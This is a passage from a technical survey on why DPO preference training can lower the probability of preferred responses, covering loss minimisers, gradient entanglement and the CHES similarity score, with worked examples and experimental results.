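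The most direct recent test of DPO against NCA is in speech generation. Vu and colleagues trained CosyVoice, a model that produces speech as a sequence of tokens, with expert speech as the preferred response and the model's own output as the rejected one. They tracked the log-probability of a fixed set of expert samples and measured the percentage of words a speech recogniser got wrong in newly generated speech. Before training, this error rate was 3.87%.

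| Source of preferred speech | Loss (β = 0.1) | Change in log-probability per token | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | DPO | −0.348 | 4.59% |
| Human recordings | NCA | +0.033 | 3.76% |
| Stronger speech model | DPO | −0.318 | 3.27% |
| Stronger speech model | NCA | +0.038 | 3.62% |

The log-probabilities moved as the theory suggests. With human recordings, 96% of the expert samples became more likely under NCA, and none did under DPO. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 widened the gap. DPO cut the log-probability by 3.5 per token and made almost 30% of the words unintelligible to the recogniser, while NCA still raised the log-probability slightly and had an error rate of 3.67%.

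The error rates did not consistently follow the probability of the preferred speech. With human recordings, the loss that preserved that probability also produced the clearer output. With speech from the stronger model, DPO made the preferred samples much less likely but still gave the lowest error rate of the four runs in the table. Vu and colleagues conclude that the probability of the preferred samples describes what training changed but does not establish that the change was an improvement. They also caution that a loss designed to raise a response's probability may not do so, because all responses share one network's parameters and an update for one also affects the others.

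## Would a perfectly minimised loss protect the preferred response?

Minimising the DPO loss does not guarantee that the preferred response will be likely, so more training may not reverse a decline in its probability. With comparisons between all possible responses, the minimum is the RLHF optimum, and even that policy can make some preferred responses less likely. With real data, the loss has many minimisers, some of which almost never produce the preferred response.

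### Why a fall is expected after fine-tuning

Rafailov and colleagues, in *From r to Q*, argue that preferred responses should lose probability under the usual recipe. They look at the average implicit reward of responses drawn from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

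Over responses drawn from the reference model, the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is the negative of a KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is zero at the start of training and below zero for every policy that differs from the reference model. If the reference model was trained with SFT on the preferred responses and has learned their distribution, those responses count as draws from it, so their average log-probability has to fall once the policy changes.

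The average log-ratio can be negative even when the policy has moved towards the best response. For example, suppose the reference model gives four responses a probability of 0.25 each, and the optimum is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The first response becomes 2.8 times as likely, a log-ratio of 1.03. The other three each fall to 0.4 times their old probability, a log-ratio of −0.92. The average of the four log-ratios is −0.43.

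The same conclusion follows from how SFT works. It looks for the model that gives the preferred responses the highest possible average log-probability. Once training reaches that maximum, any later change to the model lowers the average, whether it makes the model better or worse. This is true of any training method, not only DPO.

The argument assumes that SFT has matched the distribution of preferred responses, but a short run on a finite sample does this only roughly. The argument is also about an average, so individual preferred responses can still become more probable, as the first one does in the example.

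### Displacement without fine-tuning

If this were the whole explanation, displacement should disappear when the reference model has not been through SFT on the preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation results are consistent with this, since the implicit reward of the preferred summaries stayed above zero when they skipped SFT. They found a similar pattern with contrastive preference learning, a related method for general decision problems. Its implicit rewards rose on a bin-picking task when training started without SFT.

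Other runs gave different results. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* used DPO to train Meta's released Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, with no prior SFT on the preferred ones. The preferred summaries still lost probability on average. Of those that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three. The figure was only 36% for a much smaller Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, so this steady decline isn't universal.

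Pang and colleagues' math runs are another counterexample. Correct solutions lost probability even when Llama-2-70B-chat had not been trained on them first. The model had written all the solutions itself, so the KL identity applies to the correct and incorrect ones together. The identity allows the correct ones to rise while the incorrect ones fall by more. SFT on the preferred responses makes a fall more likely, and Pang and colleagues saw a larger fall after it, but there must also be another cause.

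### The minimum with complete data

With unlimited comparisons between all responses, the DPO loss has a single minimiser, the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$. This policy gives a response more probability than the reference model does only if the response's reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, a kind of average of the rewards of the reference model's responses that gives more weight to high rewards.

A preferred response has only beaten one other response. If both are weak, the ideal policy lowers the probability of both. In the four-response example, the preferred response in any pair drawn from the last three correctly falls from 0.25 to 0.1. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) found a related result in practice. Its best models usually came from raising the probability of some answers outside the training pairs, and raising the probability of the preferred response did not always help.

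The optimal policy need not even favour the preferred response over the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1, the preferred response's reward is 0.2 higher, and $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy multiplies the preferred response's odds against the rejected one by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which still leaves the rejected response 13.5 times as likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives higher probability to the responses that people preferred. The paper finds that when this assumption fails, DPO optimises a response's advantage relative to the reference model rather than agreement with human preferences.

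### Why the margin has no upper limit

Real datasets are far from complete. Most pairs are labelled only once, so the preferred response has won every recorded comparison. The Bradley-Terry model can assign it a 100% chance of winning only if the two rewards are infinitely far apart. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) credit this argument to Azar and colleagues and work out its consequences for DPO in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*.

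The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, or $\beta$ times the reference-relative margin. The loss falls from 0.69 at $m=0$ to 0.049 at $m=3$ and 0.000045 at $m=10$. Widening the margin always lowers the loss further, but it never reaches zero.

Fisch and colleagues prove the result for a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and for a model with a separate parameter for each response. Changing the margin of one pair then doesn't affect the others, so training can minimise each pair's loss independently. For any positive $\beta$, every global minimiser has an infinite margin on every pair, a limit that training can approach but never reach. The setting is a simplification, because a language model's responses share parameters, but Fisch and colleagues consider it closer to practice than it looks, because datasets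 have one or a few labels per pair while models have billions of parameters.

When labels disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite margin. If ten people judge the same pair and nine choose the same response, the average loss is lowest at $m=\log 9$, or 2.2. With $\beta=0.1$, that is a margin of 22. Some methods add this kind of doubt artificially. Conservative DPO treats every label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Asadi and colleagues interpret another method, IPO, as targeting a 62% preference for every pair, which is a margin of 5 with $\beta=0.1$.

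A finite margin still leaves the level open. Asadi and colleagues show that, with label probabilities of $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, a pair's loss is lowest whenever

$$\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)=\eta\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x),\qquad \eta=\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

This is one equation for two unknown probabilities, so it fixes their ratio but not their levels, as with the two policies of equal DPO loss in the discussion of NCE. With $\beta=1$, $\varepsilon=1/11$ and reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, $\eta$ is 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy the equation, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. Asadi and colleagues add that the problem also arises with ordinary DPO labels, because people usually stop training early, at a finite margin.

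### Minimisers that abandon the preferred response

A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the preferred response can add only a limited amount to the margin, while the rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit. An infinite margin therefore requires the rejected response's probability to approach zero, but it constrains the preferred response's probability very little.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a contour map of the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the rejected one. The loss is lowest along the edge where the rejected response's probability is close to zero, whatever the preferred response's probability is. With $\beta=1$, the loss is 0.37 if the preferred response's probability rises to 0.9 and the rejected one's stays at 0.1, but 0.01 if they fall to 0.04 and 0.0001 respectively.

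Fisch and colleagues give the general result that, in their setting, a policy is a global minimiser exactly when it gives no probability to any rejected response and more than zero to every preferred one. A minimiser can therefore give each preferred response a probability of only one in a billion and put all the remaining probability on responses that appear nowhere in the dataset. Fisch and colleagues compare this to overfitting, though it is an unusual kind, because the model fits every label in the data yet almost never writes anything like the preferred responses it trained on.

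A counterexample with three responses makes the same point. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, consider a dataset with one pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and a third response that the dataset does not mention:

| | $y_1$ (preferred) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
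| RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss here is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. It is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$, so the policy in the second row of the table minimises it perfectly. RLHF cannot produce that policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a positive factor and a response with zero reference probability stays at zero. Xu and colleagues, who run RLHF with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, also prove that every policy RLHF can reach with a best-fitting reward model minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some policies that minimise the DPO loss.

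This example depends on the zero in the first row. A softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so a real reference model would assign $y_3$ some tiny value, such as one in a million. RLHF could then still favour $y_3$ if the reward model overrated it. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 1.4 points over $y_1$ multiplies its relative odds by about 1.2 million. The methods therefore differ in degree. An unlikely response needs a high estimated reward to become dominant under RLHF, but it can do so without one under DPO because the DPO loss has no term for it.

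These results describe which policies share the lowest loss. One of them is the RLHF policy in the last row, so a perfectly minimised loss is compatible with both very good and very bad outcomes.

### What beta restrains

In RLHF, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In the DPO loss, $\beta$ only multiplies the margin.

With a larger $\beta$, a run changes the model less before it reaches a given loss. A loss of 0.01 requires $m=4.6$, which is a margin of 4.6 with $\beta=1$, 46 with $\beta=0.1$ and 460 with $\beta=0.01$. Each further halving of the loss adds about $0.69/\beta$ to the margin. Fisch and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ can slow the approach to a degenerate solution but cannot change where training ends up. Where labels disagree, or a method treats them as uncertain, $\beta$ also sets the finite margin at which the loss is lowest.

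On a joint fall $\beta$ has no direct hold, because an equal drop in both log-probabilities leaves the margin as it was.

In practice, much of the restraint comes from stopping training early. In the Llama run on Reddit summaries, which used $\beta=0.01$, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to those of the starting model in 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch. With more training on the same loss, that share dropped to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four. The probability of the preferred summaries fell over the same period, though this alone does not show that it caused the drop in quality.

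### A penalty that covers only the pair

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions* goes a step further and identifies a second optimisation problem that leads to the DPO loss. Let $S_x$ be the set of responses to prompt $x$ that appear in the dataset, usually just two. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

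It differs from the RLHF problem only in summing over the responses in the data instead of all possible responses, so it doesn't penalise the policy for moving probability to responses outside the data.

To see why this gives the same loss, take the optimum and shift a tiny amount of probability from one response in the pair to the other. At an optimum such a shift brings no first-order gain, so

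$$r(x,y^+)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}+1\right)=r(x,y^-)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}+1\right).$$

The ones cancel, leaving the relation between rewards and log-ratios from which DPO follows. This step involves only the two responses in the pair, so removing the penalty on every other response does not affect the derivation, although it greatly changes the optimum.

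For a response whose probability is $t$ times its reference value, the penalty is $\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ times $t\log t$. This function is zero at $t=1$, negative between 0 and 1, and lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. The full KL divergence is still never negative, because probability removed from one response goes to others, where it produces positive terms that at least offset the negative ones. When the penalty covers only the pair, those positive terms are missing, so lowering both responses below their reference probabilities makes the penalty negative.

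The paper derives a bound from this. Suppose that for each prompt, some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as that of any response in the data. Then the optimum of the restricted problem gives each response in the data, including the preferred one, at most $1/e$ of its reference probability. If a response had more than that, moving the excess to the best response outside the data would shrink the penalty without lowering the expected reward, so the original policy could not have been optimal. The reward condition is plausible because two recorded answers are rarely the best of all possible ones.

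An exact formula shows that the fall can be much larger. If $\hat r$ is the highest reward outside the data, then under the same condition

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\hat r)/\beta-1}\quad\text{for }y\in S_x,$$

and all the remaining probability goes to responses with reward $\hat r$. The following example uses $\beta=0.1$:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, penalty on all responses | Optimum, penalty on the pair only |
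|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.713 | 0.041 |
| Rejected | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| Best response outside the pair | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.956 |
| All others | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.158 | 0 |

The full penalty more than doubles the preferred response's probability, while the restricted penalty cuts it to about a seventh. Yet at both optima the preferred response is 11 times as likely as the rejected one. Both policies also imply that people choose it 55% of the time, so more labels on this pair could not distinguish the two policies.

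*Displacement-Resistant Extensions* credits an earlier, similar result for DPO alone to a 2025 revision of the C-3DPO paper, which Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since published as *C2-DPO*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions* extends the bound from the KL divergence to a wide family of penalties, each with its own factor in place of $1/e$.

### Why training need not end there

The bound applies to the restricted problem, which DPO training does not solve. Training minimises a loss that both problems share. In the table, the two optima minimise this loss equally well, as does any other policy that keeps the ratio of 11 to 1. The derivation shows that the restricted optimum is compatible with the DPO loss, but not that training selects it.

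Reaching the restricted optimum is also difficult in practice, because a model would have to move nearly all its probability to the highest-reward response outside the data. A DPO dataset contains no information about which response that is.

Actual training starts at the reference model, takes a limited number of steps and changes parameters that all responses share. The paper lists as a limitation that its results on displacement cover optimal solutions but not the optimiser's behaviour. Kong and colleagues likewise argue in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* that the constraints of real training can obscure DPO's equivalence to RLHF with an optimal reward.

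The experiments don't match the bound closely either. A factor of $1/e$ is a loss of one unit of log-probability over a whole response, but the preferred responses in Sasaki and Sato's long GPT-2 run lost 61. In Tajwar and colleagues' Mistral run, preferred responses on held-out pairs gained probability. SquaredPO is a variant of DPO whose penalty is lowest at $t=1$, which removes the forced cut. In the paper that gives the bound, preferred summaries still lost some probability under SquaredPO, though far less than under DPO.

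## Why does training push both responses down, and which pairs cause it?

Each small step of DPO training on a preference pair combines two updates, one that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and one that lowers the log-probability of the rejected response. Both updates change the same parameters, so the second can also lower the log-probability of the preferred response. If the two responses depend on the parameters in a similar way, this decrease can be larger than the increase from the first update.

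### The rate of change of a log-probability

The score vector of a response is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. Let $s_w$ be the score vector of the preferred response (the "winner") and $s_l$ that of the rejected response (the "loser").

If a loss depends only on the two log-probabilities, a training step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(d_w\,s_w-d_l\,s_l),$$

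where $\eta$ is the step size, $d_w$ the strength with which the loss pushes the preferred response up, and $d_l$ the strength with which it pushes the rejected one down. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is the inner product of its score vector with $\Delta\theta$. Dividing by $\eta$ gives the two rates of change:

$$\text{preferred: }\; d_w\|s_w\|^2-d_l\,(s_w\cdot s_l),\qquad \text{rejected: }\; d_w\,(s_w\cdot s_l)-d_l\|s_l\|^2.$$

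The term $d_w\|s_w\|^2$ is the direct effect of pushing the preferred response's probability up, and it is never negative. The term $d_l\,(s_w\cdot s_l)$ is the side effect of pushing the rejected response's probability down. It lowers the preferred response's probability whenever the two score vectors point in broadly similar directions, which Chen, Wu and colleagues found they usually do.

In DPO the two weights are always equal. Both are $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the difference between the implicit rewards. With $\beta=0.1$, that is 0.05 at the start of training, and it shrinks as the margin grows. A common weight changes the speed of both movements but not their direction, so the preferred response loses probability exactly when

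$$s_w\cdot s_l>\|s_w\|^2.$$

The margin itself changes at a rate proportional to $\|s_w-s_l\|^2$, which cannot be negative. It therefore grows in either case.

An inner product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Suppose $s_w$ has length 1, $s_l$ has length 1.5 and the cosine is 0.8. The inner product is then 1.2. With both weights set to 1, the preferred response changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one at a rate of 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Other lengths and angles give other outcomes:

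| Length of $s_w$ | Length of $s_l$ | Cosine | Preferred response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.20 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | +1.05 | +0.20 | +0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −1.50 | +1.75 |

The cosine between the two responses' score vectors cannot exceed 1, so a small DPO step on a single pair can lower the preferred response's probability only if the rejected response has the longer score vector. If the preferred response has the longer one, a high enough cosine makes both responses more likely.

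Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derived the condition above in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) and called each response's dependence on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". They observed that the rejected response often has the longer score vector. In their runs on Reddit summaries, the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses rose and fell together from step to step, including in a run where both ended higher than they began.

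### When the two weights differ

Chen, Wu and colleagues extended the analysis in 2026 to losses that score each response separately, such as the DIL family. Every loss in their comparison moves the parameters along the same two score vectors, so its design matters only through $d_w$ and $d_l$. If the cosine $\rho$ is positive, the preferred response holds its level or rises while the rejected one holds or falls when

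$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac1\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}.$$

For lengths of 1 and 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8, this range runs from 1.2 to 1.875. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is too low. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the preferred response at a rate of 0.3 and lower the rejected one at a rate of 0.45, while a ratio of 2 would raise both. The range narrows as the cosine approaches 1, which makes it hard to move two very similar responses in opposite directions. (The same paper's remedy, reward calibration, adjusts the ratio during training.)

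The ratio also helps to explain why separate scoring often prevents a lasting drop in the preferred response's probability. In the version of DIL that matches an NCE classifier, the weights are $d_w=\sigma(-\Delta_w)$ and $d_l=\sigma(\Delta_l)$, where $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in log-probability since the start of training. Both weights begin at 0.5, so the first step has the same direction as a DPO step and can also lower the preferred response's probability. But once the preferred response has lost 0.2 in log-probability and the rejected one 0.5, the weights are 0.55 and 0.38, and their ratio has risen to 1.46, which is inside the range in the example. Chen, Wu and colleagues likewise note that training may reach the desired pattern only after an early stage.

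Yuan and colleagues tested the predicted directions by training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries for one pass over the data, with several losses and no SFT beforehand. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected summaries. The preferred summaries became steadily more likely under losses that add a term for the preferred response's own probability, which raises $d_w$ without changing $d_l$.

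### A single token with independent scores must rise

The condition for a fall cannot hold in the simplest model, where each response is a single token and training can adjust the score of every token in the vocabulary independently. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens.

Under the softmax function, the score vector of the preferred token has the entry $1-p_w$ for that token and minus the token's probability for every other token. The difference $s_w-s_l$ is +1 for the preferred token, −1 for the rejected token and 0 elsewhere. With unit weights, the preferred token's log-probability therefore changes at the rate

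$$s_w\cdot(s_w-s_l)=(1-p_w)+p_l=1-p_w+p_l.$$

A probability is at most 1, so this rate is never negative. If the preferred token has a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.1, the rate is +0.5 for the preferred token and −1.5 for the rejected one. The two score vectors can still have a positive inner product, for example when a third token has most of the probability, but the inner product never exceeds $\|s_w\|^2$.

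Razin and colleagues prove the same result for a model with a frozen hidden embedding and a trainable final matrix. The rate is then multiplied by the embedding's squared length. Their proof also limits the role of the squeezing effect, a proposed cause of displacement in which training against an unlikely response moves probability to the model's most likely output. In this setting, the upward push on the preferred token always offsets any probability it loses this way.

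Displacement must therefore come from something this model leaves out. One possibility is that training also changes the hidden embedding, which affects every token's score. Razin and colleagues tested this case with full networks. They first fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on Persona, a dataset in which the model answers in one word whether it agrees with a statement, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-word responses. The preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 for every model and word pair. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the average probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. These drops depend on the geometry of the vectors that represent the tokens.

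The other possibility is that the two responses contain the same words in different contexts, as most longer responses do.

### How shared words lose probability

Pal and colleagues made this argument in 2024 for pairs that differ in only one token. Yuan and colleagues worked it out position by position, using a simplified model in which the scores at each position are parameters that the two responses share.

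Before the differing token, the two responses are identical, so the pushes up and down cancel exactly. At the differing token, the preferred token's log-probability rises at the rate $1-p_w+p_l$, as in the one-token case. After it, both responses contain the same words again, but the model predicts them from different preceding text.

Suppose the model gives the next shared word a probability of 0.9 after the preferred beginning and 0.7 after the rejected one. A word's score vector is generally longer when the word is less likely, because the model has more room to raise its probability. Training therefore pushes the shared word down in the rejected response more strongly than it pushes it up in the preferred one. If only two words are possible at this position, the shared word's log-probability in the preferred response falls at a rate of 0.04.

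This loss is small, but it recurs at every later position. If the differing tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the preferred one gains 0.2. Five shared words with these probabilities cancel that gain, and with ten, the whole response changes at a rate of −0.2. A pair can therefore raise the probability of the preferred word while lowering that of the full preferred response.

The argument assumes that the model assigns a higher probability to the shared words after the preferred beginning than after the rejected one. If the two probabilities are swapped, each shared word gains 0.12 instead. The assumption is plausible when the preferred response is well-formed and the rejected one contains an error, but it may not hold when both are fluent.

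Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-2 small, with prompts from a collection of tweets and responses that name the tweet's sentiment. They first fine-tuned the model and then ran DPO on differently worded versions of the same data:

| Preferred response (the rejected one swaps the sentiment) | Log-probability of the preferred response | Cosine of the two score vectors |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive." | Rose | Fell quickly and stayed negative |
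| "Positive sentiment." | Fell | Positive |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Fell further | Positive and higher |

They also compared the score vectors of individual tokens in a version where the responses share words before and after the difference. The vectors for "positive" and "negative" had a negative cosine similarity, while those for identical words had much higher similarities, some close to 1.

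The experiment supports the role of shared words, but the condition wrongly predicted a rise in the two versions where the preferred response became less likely, because the measured inner product did not exceed $\|s_w\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation may be too loose here. The condition also covers a single pair, whereas real training mixes many pairs and usually rescales the gradient before applying it. It explains how a fall can happen and which features of a pair favour it, but it cannot predict exactly what will happen in a training run.

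### From score vectors to hidden embeddings

Checking the gradient condition directly requires the gradient of every response, which takes a lot of compute for a large model and dataset. Razin and colleagues looked for a measure of similarity that needs less.

The analysis simplifies the network by treating every hidden embedding as a free parameter that training can change independently. In a real network, the same layers produce all the embeddings, so they change together. The simplification leaves out these layers but keeps the final matrix, which all positions in all responses share.

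Theorem 3 in the paper, which covers longer responses, describes how the preferred response's log-probability changes when training uses a single pair. One contribution comes from the vectors that represent the first tokens. The other comes from products of hidden embeddings. The products of each embedding in the preferred response with each embedding in the rejected response usually push the preferred response's log-probability down, while products between the preferred response's own embeddings usually push it up.

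Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions, where a prediction error is the difference between the token that occurs and the probabilities the model assigned. Razin and colleagues measured these coefficients for several models and datasets and found that most were positive. Setting all of them to 1 gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

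$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=H^+\cdot H^--\|H^+\|^2,$$

where $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theorem, a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient condition, $s_w\cdot s_l-\|s_w\|^2>0$, with summed embeddings in place of score vectors, because it is the gradient condition for the final matrix alone with the prediction errors left out. The part of a response's score vector that belongs to this matrix is a sum over positions, and each term combines a prediction error with a hidden embedding. The inner product of two such sums adds up the products of every pair of embeddings, one from each sum, weighted by the coefficients in the theorem. Setting every coefficient to 1 leaves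 $H^+\cdot H^-$.

Computing the score takes one forward pass through the data and no gradients. However, it leaves out other terms in the theorem, some of which always raise the preferred response's probability, so zero no longer marks the exact boundary between a rise and a fall in that probability. The score is therefore better suited to ranking the pairs in a dataset than to predicting whether the preferred response in any one pair will become more or less likely.

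### Testing the CHES score

Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, separately for each model. They took five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest scores, the highest scores, and groups centred on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO and recorded the average change in the log-probability of that subset's preferred responses. They averaged each result over three runs.

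For OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, preferred responses lost more log-probability in subsets with higher CHES percentiles. In the subsets with low scores, the preferred responses became more likely. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a second preference dataset, and with the IPO loss in place of DPO.

For comparison, they repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of small edits needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted displacement. The preferred responses gained probability in nearly every subset chosen with these measures, and lost only a little in the rest.

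This is stronger evidence than a correlation within a single run, because a separate model was trained on each subset. It also shows that the same dataset and loss can raise or lower the probability of preferred responses, depending on which pairs are chosen. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) interprets the result cautiously. It says that similar pairs may contribute more than others, and notes that the studies that attribute the drop to similarity measured it in different ways.

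### Why longer rejected responses score higher

In pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one, while in pairs with low scores the preferred response was usually longer.

This happens because the hidden embeddings of current models tend to point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different responses were positive. Each additional token in the rejected response therefore usually increases $H^+\cdot H^-$.

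As a rough illustration, take the extreme case in which every inner product between two embeddings equals 1. The CHES score then depends only on length. It is the length of the preferred response multiplied by how much longer the rejected response is. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 150, the score is 100 × 50 = 5,000. If the lengths are swapped, the score is 150 × (−50) = −7,500.

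The gradient condition is similarly linked to response length. A response's score vector is the sum of its tokens' score vectors, so its norm tends to grow with the number of tokens when those vectors overlap. A longer rejected response is then more likely to have a score vector with a larger norm than the preferred response's, which is necessary for the preferred response's probability to fall.

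Length may therefore account for part of the CHES score's success. Neither of the two competing measures was length itself, so the comparison does not separate the effect of length from that of similar content. Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalised version, which they used to filter safety data:

$$\frac{H^+\cdot H^-}{|y^+|\,|y^-|}-\frac{\|H^+\|^2}{|y^+|^2}.$$

In the illustration, this version is zero for every pair, whatever the lengths.

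### Near-identical wording

Before the CHES score, researchers had mainly linked displacement to a small edit distance between the two responses in a pair. Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that pairs with few differences can cause it, and the GPT-2 experiment is consistent with this. But edit distance did not predict displacement in UltraFeedback.

The gradient formula suggests that when two responses are nearly identical, both log-probabilities move in the same direction, and small differences in the lengths of the score vectors determine which direction. If the responses are identical, so are their score vectors, and the pair has no effect on the model. For example, if the preferred response's score vector has length 1, the rejected one's has length 1.1, and their cosine is 0.99, the preferred log-probability changes at a rate of −0.089 and the rejected one at −0.121. With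 the lengths swapped, the rates are 0.121 and 0.089. A group of near-copies can contain both kinds of pair, so their effects may partly cancel.

When the preferred response does lose probability, it loses more per unit of margin gained if the two responses are very similar. In this example the margin grows by only 0.032, so the preferred response loses 2.8 units of log-probability for each unit of margin gained. In the earlier example, with lengths of 1 and 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8, it loses 0.24. Training on a dataset built from near-copies can therefore greatly lower the probability of preferred responses, even though edit distance is a poor predictor of which pairs cause the fall in a mixed dataset.

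### Dataset size, model capacity and earlier fine-tuning

Tajwar and colleagues suggested that displacement comes from training on many examples at once, or from a model too small to fit them all. The one-word experiments show that neither is necessary, since the preferred word's probability fell in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single prompt.

More data can still make the effect worse. Razin and colleagues analysed one-token responses in a dataset with many prompts and found two ways in which another pair can lower the probability of a preferred token. The first is that the token preferred for one prompt is rejected for another. The second can occur even when the pairs don't contradict each other. Suppose the preferred answer to one prompt is "Yes", and a pair for a different prompt prefers "Sure" to "Never". If the model already assigns "Sure" a higher probability than "Never"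 given the first prompt, training on the second pair tends to lower the probability of "Yes" for the first.

The strength of this spillover depends on the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings. In one part of the Persona dataset, these inner products were all positive for the three models that Razin and colleagues tested. Each pair can therefore affect many others, and a formula for one pair does not account for the pairs' combined effect.

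Earlier fine-tuning on the preferred responses makes their probability more likely to fall, but displacement doesn't require it either. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in the one-word experiments when they started from base models without SFT.

### The steep gradient on rejected responses

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2025) offers a different explanation, based on the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities instead of the model's parameters. The gradient for the rejected response is $\pi^+/\pi^-$ times as large as that for the preferred one, where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, it is 100 times as large. As the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and that of the preferred response vanishes. Yan and colleagues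 conclude that DPO gradually stops training the model towards the preferred response and only suppresses the rejected one.

They illustrate this with a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The probability of the preferred responses rose at first and later declined, while that of the rejected ones fell towards zero and responses outside the data became more likely. In a larger experiment, they trained Baichuan2, a Chinese-English language model, on math problems and again saw the gradient grow faster for rejected responses than for preferred ones.

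However, the factor of 100 depends on measuring changes in probability rather than log-probability. A change of 0.0001 is a tenth of a probability of 0.001 but only a thousandth of a probability of 0.1. DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size throughout training, because $d_w=d_l$. When the chain rule converts the gradient for a probability $\pi$ into a gradient for the parameters, it multiplies by $\pi$, which cancels the factor of $1/\pi$ that made the gradient large. Both responses are then weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows.

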